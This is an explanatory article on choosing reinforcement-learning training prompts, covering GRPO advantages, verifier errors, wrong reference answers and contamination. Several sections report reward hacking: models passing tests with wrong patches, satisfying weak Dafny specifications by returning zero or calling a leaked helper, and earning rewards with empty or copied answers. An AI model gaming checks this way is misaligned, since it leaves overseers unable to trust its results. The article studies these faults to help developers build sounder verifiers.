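# Judging the quality of reinforcement-learning training prompts: verifiability, difficulty and test-set contamination

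## What a training prompt is and what makes one useful

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use it mainly to improve reasoning in mathematics, programming and the sciences, after the model has learned to write by predicting text. The method needs many problems, and a model learns far more from some than from others.

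In this field, a "prompt" means one training task, consisting of the question the model sees and the reference answer or tests that a program uses for scoring. For example, the question "What is the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7?" and its stored answer, 23, make up one prompt.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of how it trained a family of open models. Earlier training on human preferences scored each response with a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. The institute replaced the reward model with a checking function and assembled about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the errors that checking programs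 make, the method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination during this training, without worked solutions to copy.

### One training step

A step begins when the training program draws a batch of prompts. The policy, which is the model in its current state, writes a group of complete attempts at each prompt. Each attempt, called a rollout, contains the reasoning and the final answer. The policy generates text partly at random, so the rollouts in a group differ, and some may arrive at 23 while others do not.

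A verifier then scores every rollout, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. For math problems, it usually extracts the final answer from a marked place, such as a box, and compares it with the reference answer. For programming problems, it runs the code against test cases. The training program then adjusts the policy to make rollouts that scored above their group's average more probable and those below it less probable. The adjusted policy attempts the next batch.

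For R1-Zero, DeepSeek drew 32 questions per step and sampled 16 rollouts for each, or about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. Each rollout could run to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), a limit DeepSeek later doubled. A prompt that teaches the policy nothing wastes a lot of compute, because the policy still generates 16 long attempts each time the prompt comes up.

The comparison within a group comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at first with a learned reward model doing the scoring. If the G rollouts in a group receive rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

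$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the rollout up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size of the number sets the strength of the push. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

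Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for the remainder puzzle and two of them end in the correct answer, 23. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct rollouts are 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Apart from rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero, so the larger upward push on the two correct rollouts balances the smaller downward push on the six wrong ones.

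Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If one of the two successful rollouts contains a mistake that happens to cancel out, the tokens in that mistake also get +1.73.

If a stronger policy solves the same puzzle in six rollouts of eight, the magnitudes of the two advantages swap, giving +0.58 for a correct rollout and −1.73 for a wrong one. If all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verifier's scores.

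*OR Else* (2026), which proposes a different update rule, notes that the estimate depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation changes the advantages in the example to +1.62 and −0.54. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts agree. A later variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, so the two advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. The Allen Institute used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing rollouts within groups. All of these methods count as RLVR because of where the reward comes from.

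### What the prompt contributes

The usual alternative, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce a written solution to each question. It raises the probability of every token in that solution, regardless of what the model would have written itself. *DeepSeekMath* expresses both methods in a single formula. SFT takes both the question and the solution from the dataset and gives every token a weight of 1, while GRPO takes only the question from the dataset, trains on text the policy generates, and uses weights that depend on the reward.

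An SFT example is thus roughly as good as the solution in it. An RLVR prompt gives the model no solution to imitate, because only the verifier sees the reference answer. It supplies a question and a way to score attempts, and the policy learns from its own rollouts. The prompt's quality therefore depends on the verifier and the policy as well as on its text. The remainder puzzle is a bad prompt if the verifier compares raw strings and rejects "x = 23". Even with a perfect verifier, it is a bad prompt for a policy that always solves it.

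*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that a model can still learn from a question after being fine-tuned on its solution. The reinforcement-learning stage used about 144,000 questions from the model's fine-tuning data. Training on them again, this time with the model's own sampled attempts, raised accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The comparison is not clean, because the reward model added new information about which answers were right.

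Researchers describe how difficult a prompt is for a policy by its pass rate, p, which is the probability that the policy solves the prompt in a single rollout. During training, p can only be estimated from a sample of rollouts. As *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes, eight rollouts can only give an estimate of 0/8, 1/8 and so on up to 8/8. If two of the eight are correct, the estimate is 0.25, but the true pass rate may well be higher or lower. The pass rate also changes as the policy learns, so an estimate made before training becomes outdated as training proceeds.

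Developers have drawn practical conclusions from this dependence. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on training a small reasoning model, treats the choice of difficulty as part of the learning algorithm and describes filtering the prompts again as the model improves. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the R1 report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) name hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power as the key to better reasoning, rather than large-scale human annotation. The questions should not be so hard that the policy never solves them, because then it has no successful rollout to reinforce.

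### Two early statements of what a good prompt is

Two teams wrote down their criteria in early 2025, within weeks of each other. The technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the training of a model that reasons over text and images, and defines a good prompt set by three properties:

- Diverse coverage: the prompts span many disciplines, such as the sciences, programming and general reasoning.
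- Balanced difficulty: the set has a well-spread mixture of easy, moderate and difficult questions.
- Accurate evaluability: a verifier can assess answers objectively and reliably, so that the score reflects correct reasoning and not a superficial pattern or a lucky guess.

The other list comes from Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, who built a public dataset of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. They set three requirements:

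- Uniquely verifiable: the problem has a single correct answer that a checker can reliably confirm.
- Open-ended: a model cannot easily solve the problem by guessing, as it might with multiple choice.
- Closed-form: the answer is an expression such as a number or a formula, and not a proof.

The lists overlap less than they seem to. Coverage and balance are properties of a whole set of prompts, while the three requirements of Albalak and colleagues apply to one problem at a time, and all three spell out what "accurate evaluability" would mean in mathematics. Difficulty is not among them, which makes sense for a public dataset. Albalak and colleagues had no single model in mind, so they kept a wide range of difficulties for users to choose from. The Moonshot team had a particular model to train and could estimate each prompt's pass rate by having a fine-tuned model answer it ten times.

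Accurate evaluability also requires a score that reflects correct reasoning, which the verifier cannot provide. The correctness score in *Kimi k1.5* depends only on the final answer, and the added length term favours shorter responses rather than sounder ones. The team therefore has to address this through its choice of prompts, keeping questions whose answers are difficult to reach without sound reasoning and excluding types that are easy to answer correctly by luck.

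The closed-form requirement is different because it depends on what the checker can handle. A proof has no short answer to compare, so a program that matches answers cannot score it. Proof checkers, which Gupta and Joshi count among the verifiers now in use, can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, so using one makes some of the problems that the requirement rules out usable.

Strict criteria exclude a lot of data. Albalak and colleagues started with about 643,000 problems from existing collections, and their filters kept about 204,000, just under a third. They then rewrote about 47,000 multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, bringing the total to 251,000.

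Neither list mentions contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, although Albalak and colleagues did remove exact matches with two test sets. The more recent *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes contamination a separate criterion, alongside verifiability and learnability (problems neither too easy nor too hard). To test whether these criteria predict results, Huang and colleagues scored six mathematics datasets on all three, trained models on each dataset and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the score and the trained models' average accuracy was 0.66 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.60 for one with 8 billion. Both correlations are positive, but with only six datasets, correlations of this size could be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues chose the weights in the score by searching over possible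 values. The case for the criteria rests more on how the training step works than on these correlations.

### Tasks that come with an environment

Many prompts now train agents, which are models that act through a computer over many steps. These prompts need more than a question and an answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a group of open models, builds programming tasks from pull requests, which are changes programmers have submitted to a software project. Each task has four parts: the project's code from before the change, an instruction that describes the change without giving away the solution, an isolated environment for running the tests, and a verifier. *CodeMidas* (2026), which also generates programming tasks, keeps the verifier outside the environment until grading, so the agent cannot read the tests while it works.

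A prompt with more parts can go wrong in more ways, because the parts have to agree with one another. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires at minimum that the verifier return 0 on the starting state of the environment and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. This condition catches broken tasks but not those whose verifier also accepts wrong results. For example, if the instruction is to enter a meeting for Tuesday at ten and the verifier only checks for a new calendar entry, the verifier meets this condition but also returns 1 for a meeting on Friday.

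Lax verifiers of this kind appear to be common. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used a language model to audit three pools of command-line tasks, reading each task's instruction, verifier and environment together. Weak verification was the main defect in all three pools. In the cleanest pool, the model passed 35.8% of tasks as sound and flagged 40.4% because the verifier could accept work that did not solve the task. The model may have overcounted or undercounted defects, but so many are unlikely to come from just a few careless task writers.

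### The questions a prompt must pass

For a puzzle and a software repository alike, the checks come down to five questions:

1. Can the verifier recognise a correct answer in whatever form the model writes it, and reject a wrong one?
2. Is the reference answer, or the set of tests, itself right?
3. Would a model that skipped the reasoning and guessed still be likely to earn the reward?
4. Does the current policy solve the prompt sometimes, but not always?
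5. Does the prompt repeat or closely resemble a question in the tests that will later measure the model?

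## Check that a correct answer can be recognised automatically

Some answers are much easier for a verifier to compare than others. The answer to the remainder puzzle is a single whole number, but if the question asked for the two smallest such numbers, the policy might write "23 and 128", "128, 23" or two separate boxes, and the verifier would need a rule for each.

### Answers that a verifier can score

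Albalak and colleagues filtered out problems whose answers take an unsuitable form. Of the 643,374 problems they collected, the filters flagged 87,984 as multi-part questions and 40,509 as proofs, with some problems matching more than one filter. They dropped multi-part questions because researchers had not settled how to reward a rollout that gets only some parts right. They dropped proofs because a correct proof can take many forms, and they saw no quick way to check one written in ordinary language.

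Each of these filters combined a text search with a language model. The search looked for patterns such as "(1)" followed by "(2)" for multi-part questions, and the phrases "prove that" and "a proof" for proofs. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, classified each problem. After every trial run, the team read 100 problems that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not, then added difficult mistakes to the model's instructions as examples. They stopped once recall, the share of unwanted problems that the filter catches, passed 98%. A sample of 100 cannot establish such a high figure very firmly, because even if none of the 100 unflagged problems was multi-part, up to about 3% of all unflagged problems still could be.

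A filter tuned to miss almost no unsuitable problems also removes usable ones, as Albalak and colleagues acknowledge. The filter's two halves, a text search and a model, often disagreed. In one collection of school word problems, the text search flagged about 14,000 more problems as multi-part than the model did. A numbered list inside an ordinary question would be enough to trigger it. For proofs, the model flagged about 10,000 more problems than the text search, which cannot catch a question that begins "Show that". An attempt to recover usable problems could start with those that only one half flagged.

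For collections without separate answers, the team kept a problem only if its written solution contained exactly one boxed answer. They also removed problems that might depend on missing material. A policy that cannot see what a question refers to can earn the reward only by luck. The team removed 625 competition problems that included code for drawing a figure, assuming that a model would need to see the figure. They also removed every problem with a hyperlink, because the link might lead to a theorem the solver needs, although it might lead only to the problem's source.

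Some of these limits come from the verifier rather than the problem. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to compare answers. It handles multi-part questions and sequences as well as numbers and formulas, but their test set leaves out proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with no specified margin of error.

Some questions have several valid answers, and a verifier that stores only one of them will reject the rest. Without the words "smallest positive", for example, the remainder puzzle has infinitely many answers, including 23, 128 and 233. If the reference answer lists a few alternatives, Liu and colleagues recommend accepting a response that matches any of them. If there are infinitely many valid answers, a short program can test the response instead, in this case by dividing the policy's number by 3, 5 and 7 and checking the remainders.

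*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) applies this idea to university-level algebra and number theory, with a separate checking program for each theorem. A language model wrote the programs, so one of the researchers checked them by independently judging 177 of the trained models' outputs, of which the programs had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The researcher found no wrong verdict caused by a faulty program. This is encouraging, but the sample covers only a small part of a set with thousands of tasks.

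Equivalence can also be the wrong test. If the question is "Simplify 12/36", a verifier that accepts anything equal to 1/3 will accept 12/36, so the policy can get the reward by copying the fraction from the question. Liu and colleagues found that language models and formula-matching tools commonly make this mistake.

### Rule-based checkers mostly reject correct answers

A rule-based checker puts the extracted answer into a standard form before comparing it with the reference answer. It may compare the two as strings, compare their numerical values within a tolerance, or use a computer algebra program. A checker that only compares strings rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". More complex checkers accept this pair but can still fail to match equal quantities in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

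Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on responses to problems from four training datasets, using GPT-4o to decide which responses were correct. More than 99% of the responses the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct responses on average, so about one in seven correct responses would have gone unrewarded. On the most challenging dataset, the figure fell to 78%. It also fell when stronger models wrote the responses, because those models solve harder problems whose answers the checkers more often misjudge. A checker may therefore need retesting as the policy improves.

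Gupta and Joshi cite a more alarming audit, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this audit for *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in the Big-Math dataset four times, then asked two language models to re-judge the responses that had a boxed answer but failed a widely used checker. The two models agreed that about 87,000 of these were correct. The team read 200 of those and disagreed with one. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were differences in language (such as extra words in one answer), formatting and notation.

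The 38.5% is a share of rejections, whereas the 14% that Huang, Zeng and colleagues found is a share of correct responses, but the two are roughly consistent. Four attempts at about 250,000 problems make about a million responses, of which the checker accepted at most about 775,000. Even if all of those were correct, the 87,000 wrongly rejected responses would be about 10% of all correct responses. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some responses had no box and never reached the comparison.

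Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the checkers on rewritten reference answers instead of model responses. The rewrites, such as adding a full stop, cannot change an answer's meaning, so every rejection is certain to be an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them, which accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, used the same library, Math-Verify. One configuration looked for plain expressions and one looked for formulas in LaTeX, the usual typesetting notation for mathematics. The two disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

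With the LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, the checker accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. A few lines of code to strip such characters would prevent most of these errors.

The highest figure overstates how well its checker, a string-comparison program, performs. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer within its stated scope, so this score leaves out the sets and unreduced fractions in the test, all of which the checker rejected. Including them would lower the score to about 87%. These percentages are not error rates for training, because a policy does not produce all the rewrites equally often, but they show that two teams using the same prompts, and even the same library, can get very different rewards.

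Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One of the four treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Off-by-one mistakes are easy to make in problems that ask how many arrangements exist, so this tolerance can reward a wrong count.

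### Unit tests mostly accept wrong programs

Unit tests cover only chosen inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong on others. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list, and none of the test lists contains a repeated number. A function that sorts the list and deletes duplicates passes every test and receives the full reward.

Researchers can estimate how often this happens by adding tests, as two studies cited by Gupta and Joshi did. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, 80-fold, and models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Zhang (2026) examined MBPP, a similar set, and found that its original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs from an untrained base model that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of the programs on which the tests disagreed in this way were wrong. Adding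 tests can therefore remove false positives but also create false negatives.

Tasks for software agents rely on the same kind of check, but the programs are much larger. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) reports that an attacking model found a wrong patch (a change to the code) that passed the tests on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Gupta and Joshi report 28.5%, a figure from an early version of Rajan's paper. Rajan corrected it after comparing each passing patch with the reference patch and finding that, on three of the tasks, the supposedly wrong patch was the correct one.

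A stronger attacking model raised the rate to 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Rajan counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and some of those differences may be harmless. When only differences on cases mentioned in the task description count, the rates drop to 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one. Both attackers also saw part of the reference patch, which a policy in training would not see.

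These attacks measure what the tests would allow. To find out what the tests had actually rewarded, Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case that the task described. A language model reviewed those patches and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and two reviews together gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the verdicts. An error rate of roughly one in fifteen is far lower than the attack rates suggest, but still high enough to matter in a set of thousands.

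Tests can also be too strict, particularly when a language model writes them. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected correct patches too.

### Model-based verifiers lean towards accepting

A model-based verifier is a language model that checks whether the policy's answer agrees with the reference answer. It can recognise that 3 hours is 180 minutes without a special rule for units. When it errs, it usually accepts a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi rely mainly on evidence from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), who tested a rule-based checker and a language model on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark.

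Some automatic graders are too strict rather than too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on answering questions about statutes, found that a language model graded more strictly than people did, sometimes rejecting answers that agreed with the facts but left out detail. Gupta and Joshi also describe AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that rejects many correct responses.

| Verifier | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted |
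|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Language model, legal questions | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The legal figures are shares of the correct answers and of the wrong answers, calculated from the study's shares of all answers. The rows come from different tasks and sets of responses, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between the two language models is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it supports Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that whether a verifier tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type.

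Some model-based verifiers also accept responses that contain no answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B approved responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 approved them 6.0% of the time. Both models are old, but their rates differ so much that a developer should test the particular model that will do the scoring, especially since a policy may discover such responses during training.

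Combining the two kinds of verifier can recover some of the correct answers that rules reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues ran a rule-based checker first, then used a small language model to check only the responses it rejected. The combination recognised about three percentage points more of the correct responses than the rules alone, and over 98% of the responses it accepted were still correct. Because the language model checks only rejected responses, it cannot overturn a correct acceptance, but it can accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected.

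### Formal proofs and the statements they prove

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. This shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem, because someone has to translate one into the other. If the translation mistakenly assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows and the proof is worthless. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks in which Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements, which are too easy to prove, and false ones, which are impossible to prove.

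The same gap affects programs. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification of what a function must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it on every permitted input. This is stronger than testing a few inputs, provided the specification describes the intended task. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model on Dafny tasks, and its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read some of the rewarded programs and found two kinds of faulty specification.

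The first kind was too weak. One packing problem required only that the result be at least zero. The model returned zero every time, which met the requirement, so the verifier accepted it.

The second kind revealed the solution. In another task, the model had to write a program to compute the area of a farm that remains after some land is taken out, and the specification included a helper function that computed exactly this area. The model's program only called that function. This kind of leakage happens because the policy must be given the specification to satisfy it, whereas in an ordinary mathematics prompt only the verifier has access to the reference answer.

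A good specification describes the result without showing how to produce it. For a sorting function, it can require that the output be in order and contain exactly the same elements as the input. A program that returns an empty list would pass if the specification required only that the output be in order. If the specification included a complete sorting function, the policy would only need to call it.

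Tan then filtered a wider pool of Dafny tasks. A language model gave each task three scores from 0 to 3: the specification's faithfulness (how well it matches the plain-language task), the specification's leakage, and the task's difficulty. Tan kept tasks with a faithfulness score of at least 2, little leakage and a difficulty of at least 1, which reduced the pool from 2,334 to 1,149. Only 196 of the 677 tasks derived from APPS, the programming problems used in the first run, remained.

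After filtering, rewards were much lower, with the average on held-out tasks peaking at 0.247 and ending at 0.097. Tan takes this as a sign that the model could no longer earn rewards so easily through faulty specifications. That is plausible, but the filter also removed the easiest tasks, and the second run used other sources and a different output format, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from better specifications. The examples Tan found in the first run are stronger evidence because they show how a program can earn the reward without doing the task.

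### Testing the verifier before training

A developer can find many of these faults without training anything. The test is to give the verifier the reference answer, then equivalent rewrites of it, then answers known to be wrong. For a problem whose reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, the inputs might look like this:

| Answer given to the verifier | Expected verdict | Likely fault if the verdict differs |
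|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | Accept | The verifier cannot read its own reference answer |
| `\frac{1}{2}.` | Accept | It does not strip punctuation |
| `0.5` | Accept | It compares only the text |
| `2/4` | Accept, unless the question asks for lowest terms | It cannot reduce fractions, or ignores the instruction to do so |
| `1/3` | Reject | Its comparison is too loose |
| An empty box | Reject | It treats a missing answer as a match |

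Large reference answers also need an off-by-one case, such as 10,001 for 10,000. The developer should record crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Otherwise, a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer would seem to reject them all correctly. One checker in Xin's audit returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, although it was right about all the others.

For programming tasks, the reference program should pass the tests and deliberately broken versions should fail. Running the tests is safer than asking a language model to predict the results. Rajan's model judge predicted that new tests would block wrong patches, but running the tests contradicted it in 30 of the 61 cases that could be settled. For tasks that produce data, Rajan altered correct outputs by scaling them, shuffling rows or deleting values, and the graders for 5 of 40 scientific tasks accepted clearly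 wrong results. A language model's separate attempts to cheat on these tasks had exposed none of the five faults. For a formal specification, the equivalent test is to submit a program that returns a constant or an empty list.

Invented cases cover only the mistakes that the developer thought of. To find others, the developer can sample real rollouts from the policy, both accepted and rejected, and either read them by hand or run a second verifier on them to see where the two verifiers disagree.

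If a fault recurs across many prompts, as the trailing full stop does, one change to the verifier fixes it everywhere. If it affects only one prompt, the developer can often rewrite the question to specify the form of the answer, or list further valid answers. Removing the prompt is the last resort, and removing many prompts this way can weaken the model. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on questions with easily verified answers did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to verify.

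## Check that the reference answers are right

Even a verifier that compares answers perfectly gives the wrong reward when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose someone overlooked the word "smallest" in the remainder puzzle and entered 128 as the reference answer. The verifier would then reject every rollout that gives the correct answer, 23.

The effect on training depends on whether the policy ever writes the wrong reference answer, 128. If two rollouts in a group of eight end in 23, one in 128 and five in other numbers, the rollout with 128 gets an advantage of +2.65. The other seven, including the two correct ones, get −0.38. If no rollout ends in 128, all eight score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference "active" if the policy can produce it and "inactive" if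 it cannot. A typing error that turns 23 into 23,000 will therefore mostly waste rollouts, but if the reference contains a mistake that the policy tends to make, training will reinforce that mistake.

### Where wrong references come from

Wrong references are common even in well-known datasets. Gupta and Joshi report that they affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions. ("Label" is another word for a reference answer or judgement.)

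The rate can be much higher when the question is ambiguous. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) drew 600 training examples at random from BIRD, a dataset that pairs plain-language questions with database queries written in SQL. They had to correct 372 of them, or 62%. For example, a question about a shop's "top customer" may leave unclear whether to count orders or money, and the right query also depends on how the database stores its data.

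In mathematics, the reference answer may be right but incomplete. Zhu and Kang found that 9.0% of the problems in one set had valid answers that the reference left out. That set contained only problems on which a model's usual answer had disagreed with the reference, so the share in an ordinary dataset is probably lower.

Some reference answers come from a model, usually as the answer it gives most often across its attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, most of the other rollouts usually give different wrong answers, so the verifier correctly gives them 0. The share of wrong rewards can therefore be much smaller than the share of wrong references.

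### What each check catches and what it throws away

The easiest check is to compare answers across collections. If two collections contain the same problem with different answers, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. Matching answers are limited evidence of correctness, because collections often copy from each other and may share an error. A developer who keeps only problems with matching answers also loses every problem that appears in just one collection, including newly written ones.

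Another check is to have several strong models solve each problem without seeing the reference, and keep the problem only if they all reach the stored answer. This removes most wrong references, but it also discards many difficult problems whose references are right. If three models make independent mistakes and each solves a problem 90% of the time, all three reach a correct reference 73% of the time. If each solves it only 40% of the time, that falls to 6%, so the filter discards nearly all such problems. Real models also share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, carried only about as much information as two independent ones.

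A less strict rule keeps a problem if at least one attempt reaches the stored answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each problem and dropped the problems that the model always or never solved. They did this to control difficulty, but it also removes problems whose reference answers no response can match. The rule can also discard hard problems with correct references. If a problem's pass rate is 5%, there is a 44% chance that all 16 attempts fail, and at a pass rate of 1%, the chance is 85%. On graph puzzles, the team's smaller models never succeeded in 16 attempts, so they used only larger models there.

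This rule also misses the more harmful errors. It removes inactive references but keeps active ones, such as 128 in the example above, because the policy sometimes produces them. To find active ones, a developer has to look at the answers that do not match the reference. If many attempts agree on a different answer, either the reference is wrong or the model makes a consistent mistake, and someone should find out which.

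Yang and colleagues automated this step during training. Their method replaces a reference with the policy's most common answer if that answer's share of rollouts has been rising and it was usually the most common answer in earlier passes too. They trained Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, half of which had corrupted references that the model was unlikely ever to produce. Replacement raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%, about what the model reached without replacement when only 10% of the references were corrupted.

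The method can overwrite correct references on problems that the policy consistently gets wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions but on 73% of the much harder questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

Human review can save hard problems that automatic filters would discard, but it is slow. For the SQL examples, one researcher proposed each correction, another checked it, and a third settled disagreements, which was necessary for only two of the 600 examples. Competition mathematics is harder to review this way because few reviewers can solve the most difficult problems, and those who can't may be tempted to drop them. It makes sense to use the automatic checks to choose which problems people review, and to delete a problem only when nobody can establish its answer.

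### How much of the learning signal survives

A simple model of errors gives a first estimate of the damage. Let a be the false-positive rate, the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong rollout, and let b be the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. Assume that errors strike at random, so that they depend on nothing except whether the rollout is correct. A correct rollout then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. If the pass rate is p, the average reward is

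$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + Jp, \qquad \text{where } J = 1 - a - b$$

Subtracting this average from each expected reward gives the expected advantages, for an algorithm such as Dr. GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation:

$$\text{correct: } (1-b) - (a + Jp) = J(1-p) \qquad\quad \text{wrong: } a - (a + Jp) = -Jp$$

With no errors, the advantages would be 1 − p and −p. The errors therefore multiply both by J.

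If the remainder puzzle has the right reference, a pass rate of 0.25, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, then J = 0.7 and the average reward is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. A correct rollout's expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.275 = 0.525, which is 70% of the 0.75 it would get without errors. A wrong rollout's expected advantage is 0.1 − 0.275 = −0.175, which is 70% of the −0.25 it would get without errors.

Standard GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the recorded rewards, which the errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gap between a correct and a wrong rollout is then J/σ. In the example, the errors reduce this gap from 1/0.433 = 2.31 to 0.7/0.447 = 1.57, or 68% of its error-free size.

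In their analysis, the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. They conclude that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, and that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. Based on their equations, this estimate seems to understate the delay late in training. With a perfect verifier, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the verifier rejects some correct answers at random, that probability falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the delay grows as the policy approaches perfect accuracy.

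Real training also stops at some point, so slower learning can mean a lower score. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, in two passes through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. So the two kinds of error are not quite interchangeable, even when J is the same.

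A wrong reference violates the assumption that verifier errors are random, because it causes the same errors every time the prompt comes up. For that prompt, the verifier rejects every correct rollout, so b = 1 and J = −a. If no rollout reaches the stored answer, a and J are both zero. If some do, J is negative and training pushes the policy away from the correct answer. A dataset with some wrong references contains both these prompts and prompts whose J is close to 1, and researchers disagree about how well the good prompts make up for the bad ones.

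### The dispute over how much wrong labels matter

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve greatly without any correct labels. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. To make wrong labels, they sampled 64 responses to each problem, took the most common answer and kept only the problems on which it was wrong. They then rewarded the model for giving that answer. Other runs used different rewards.

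| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The true reference answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The most common answer, only where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
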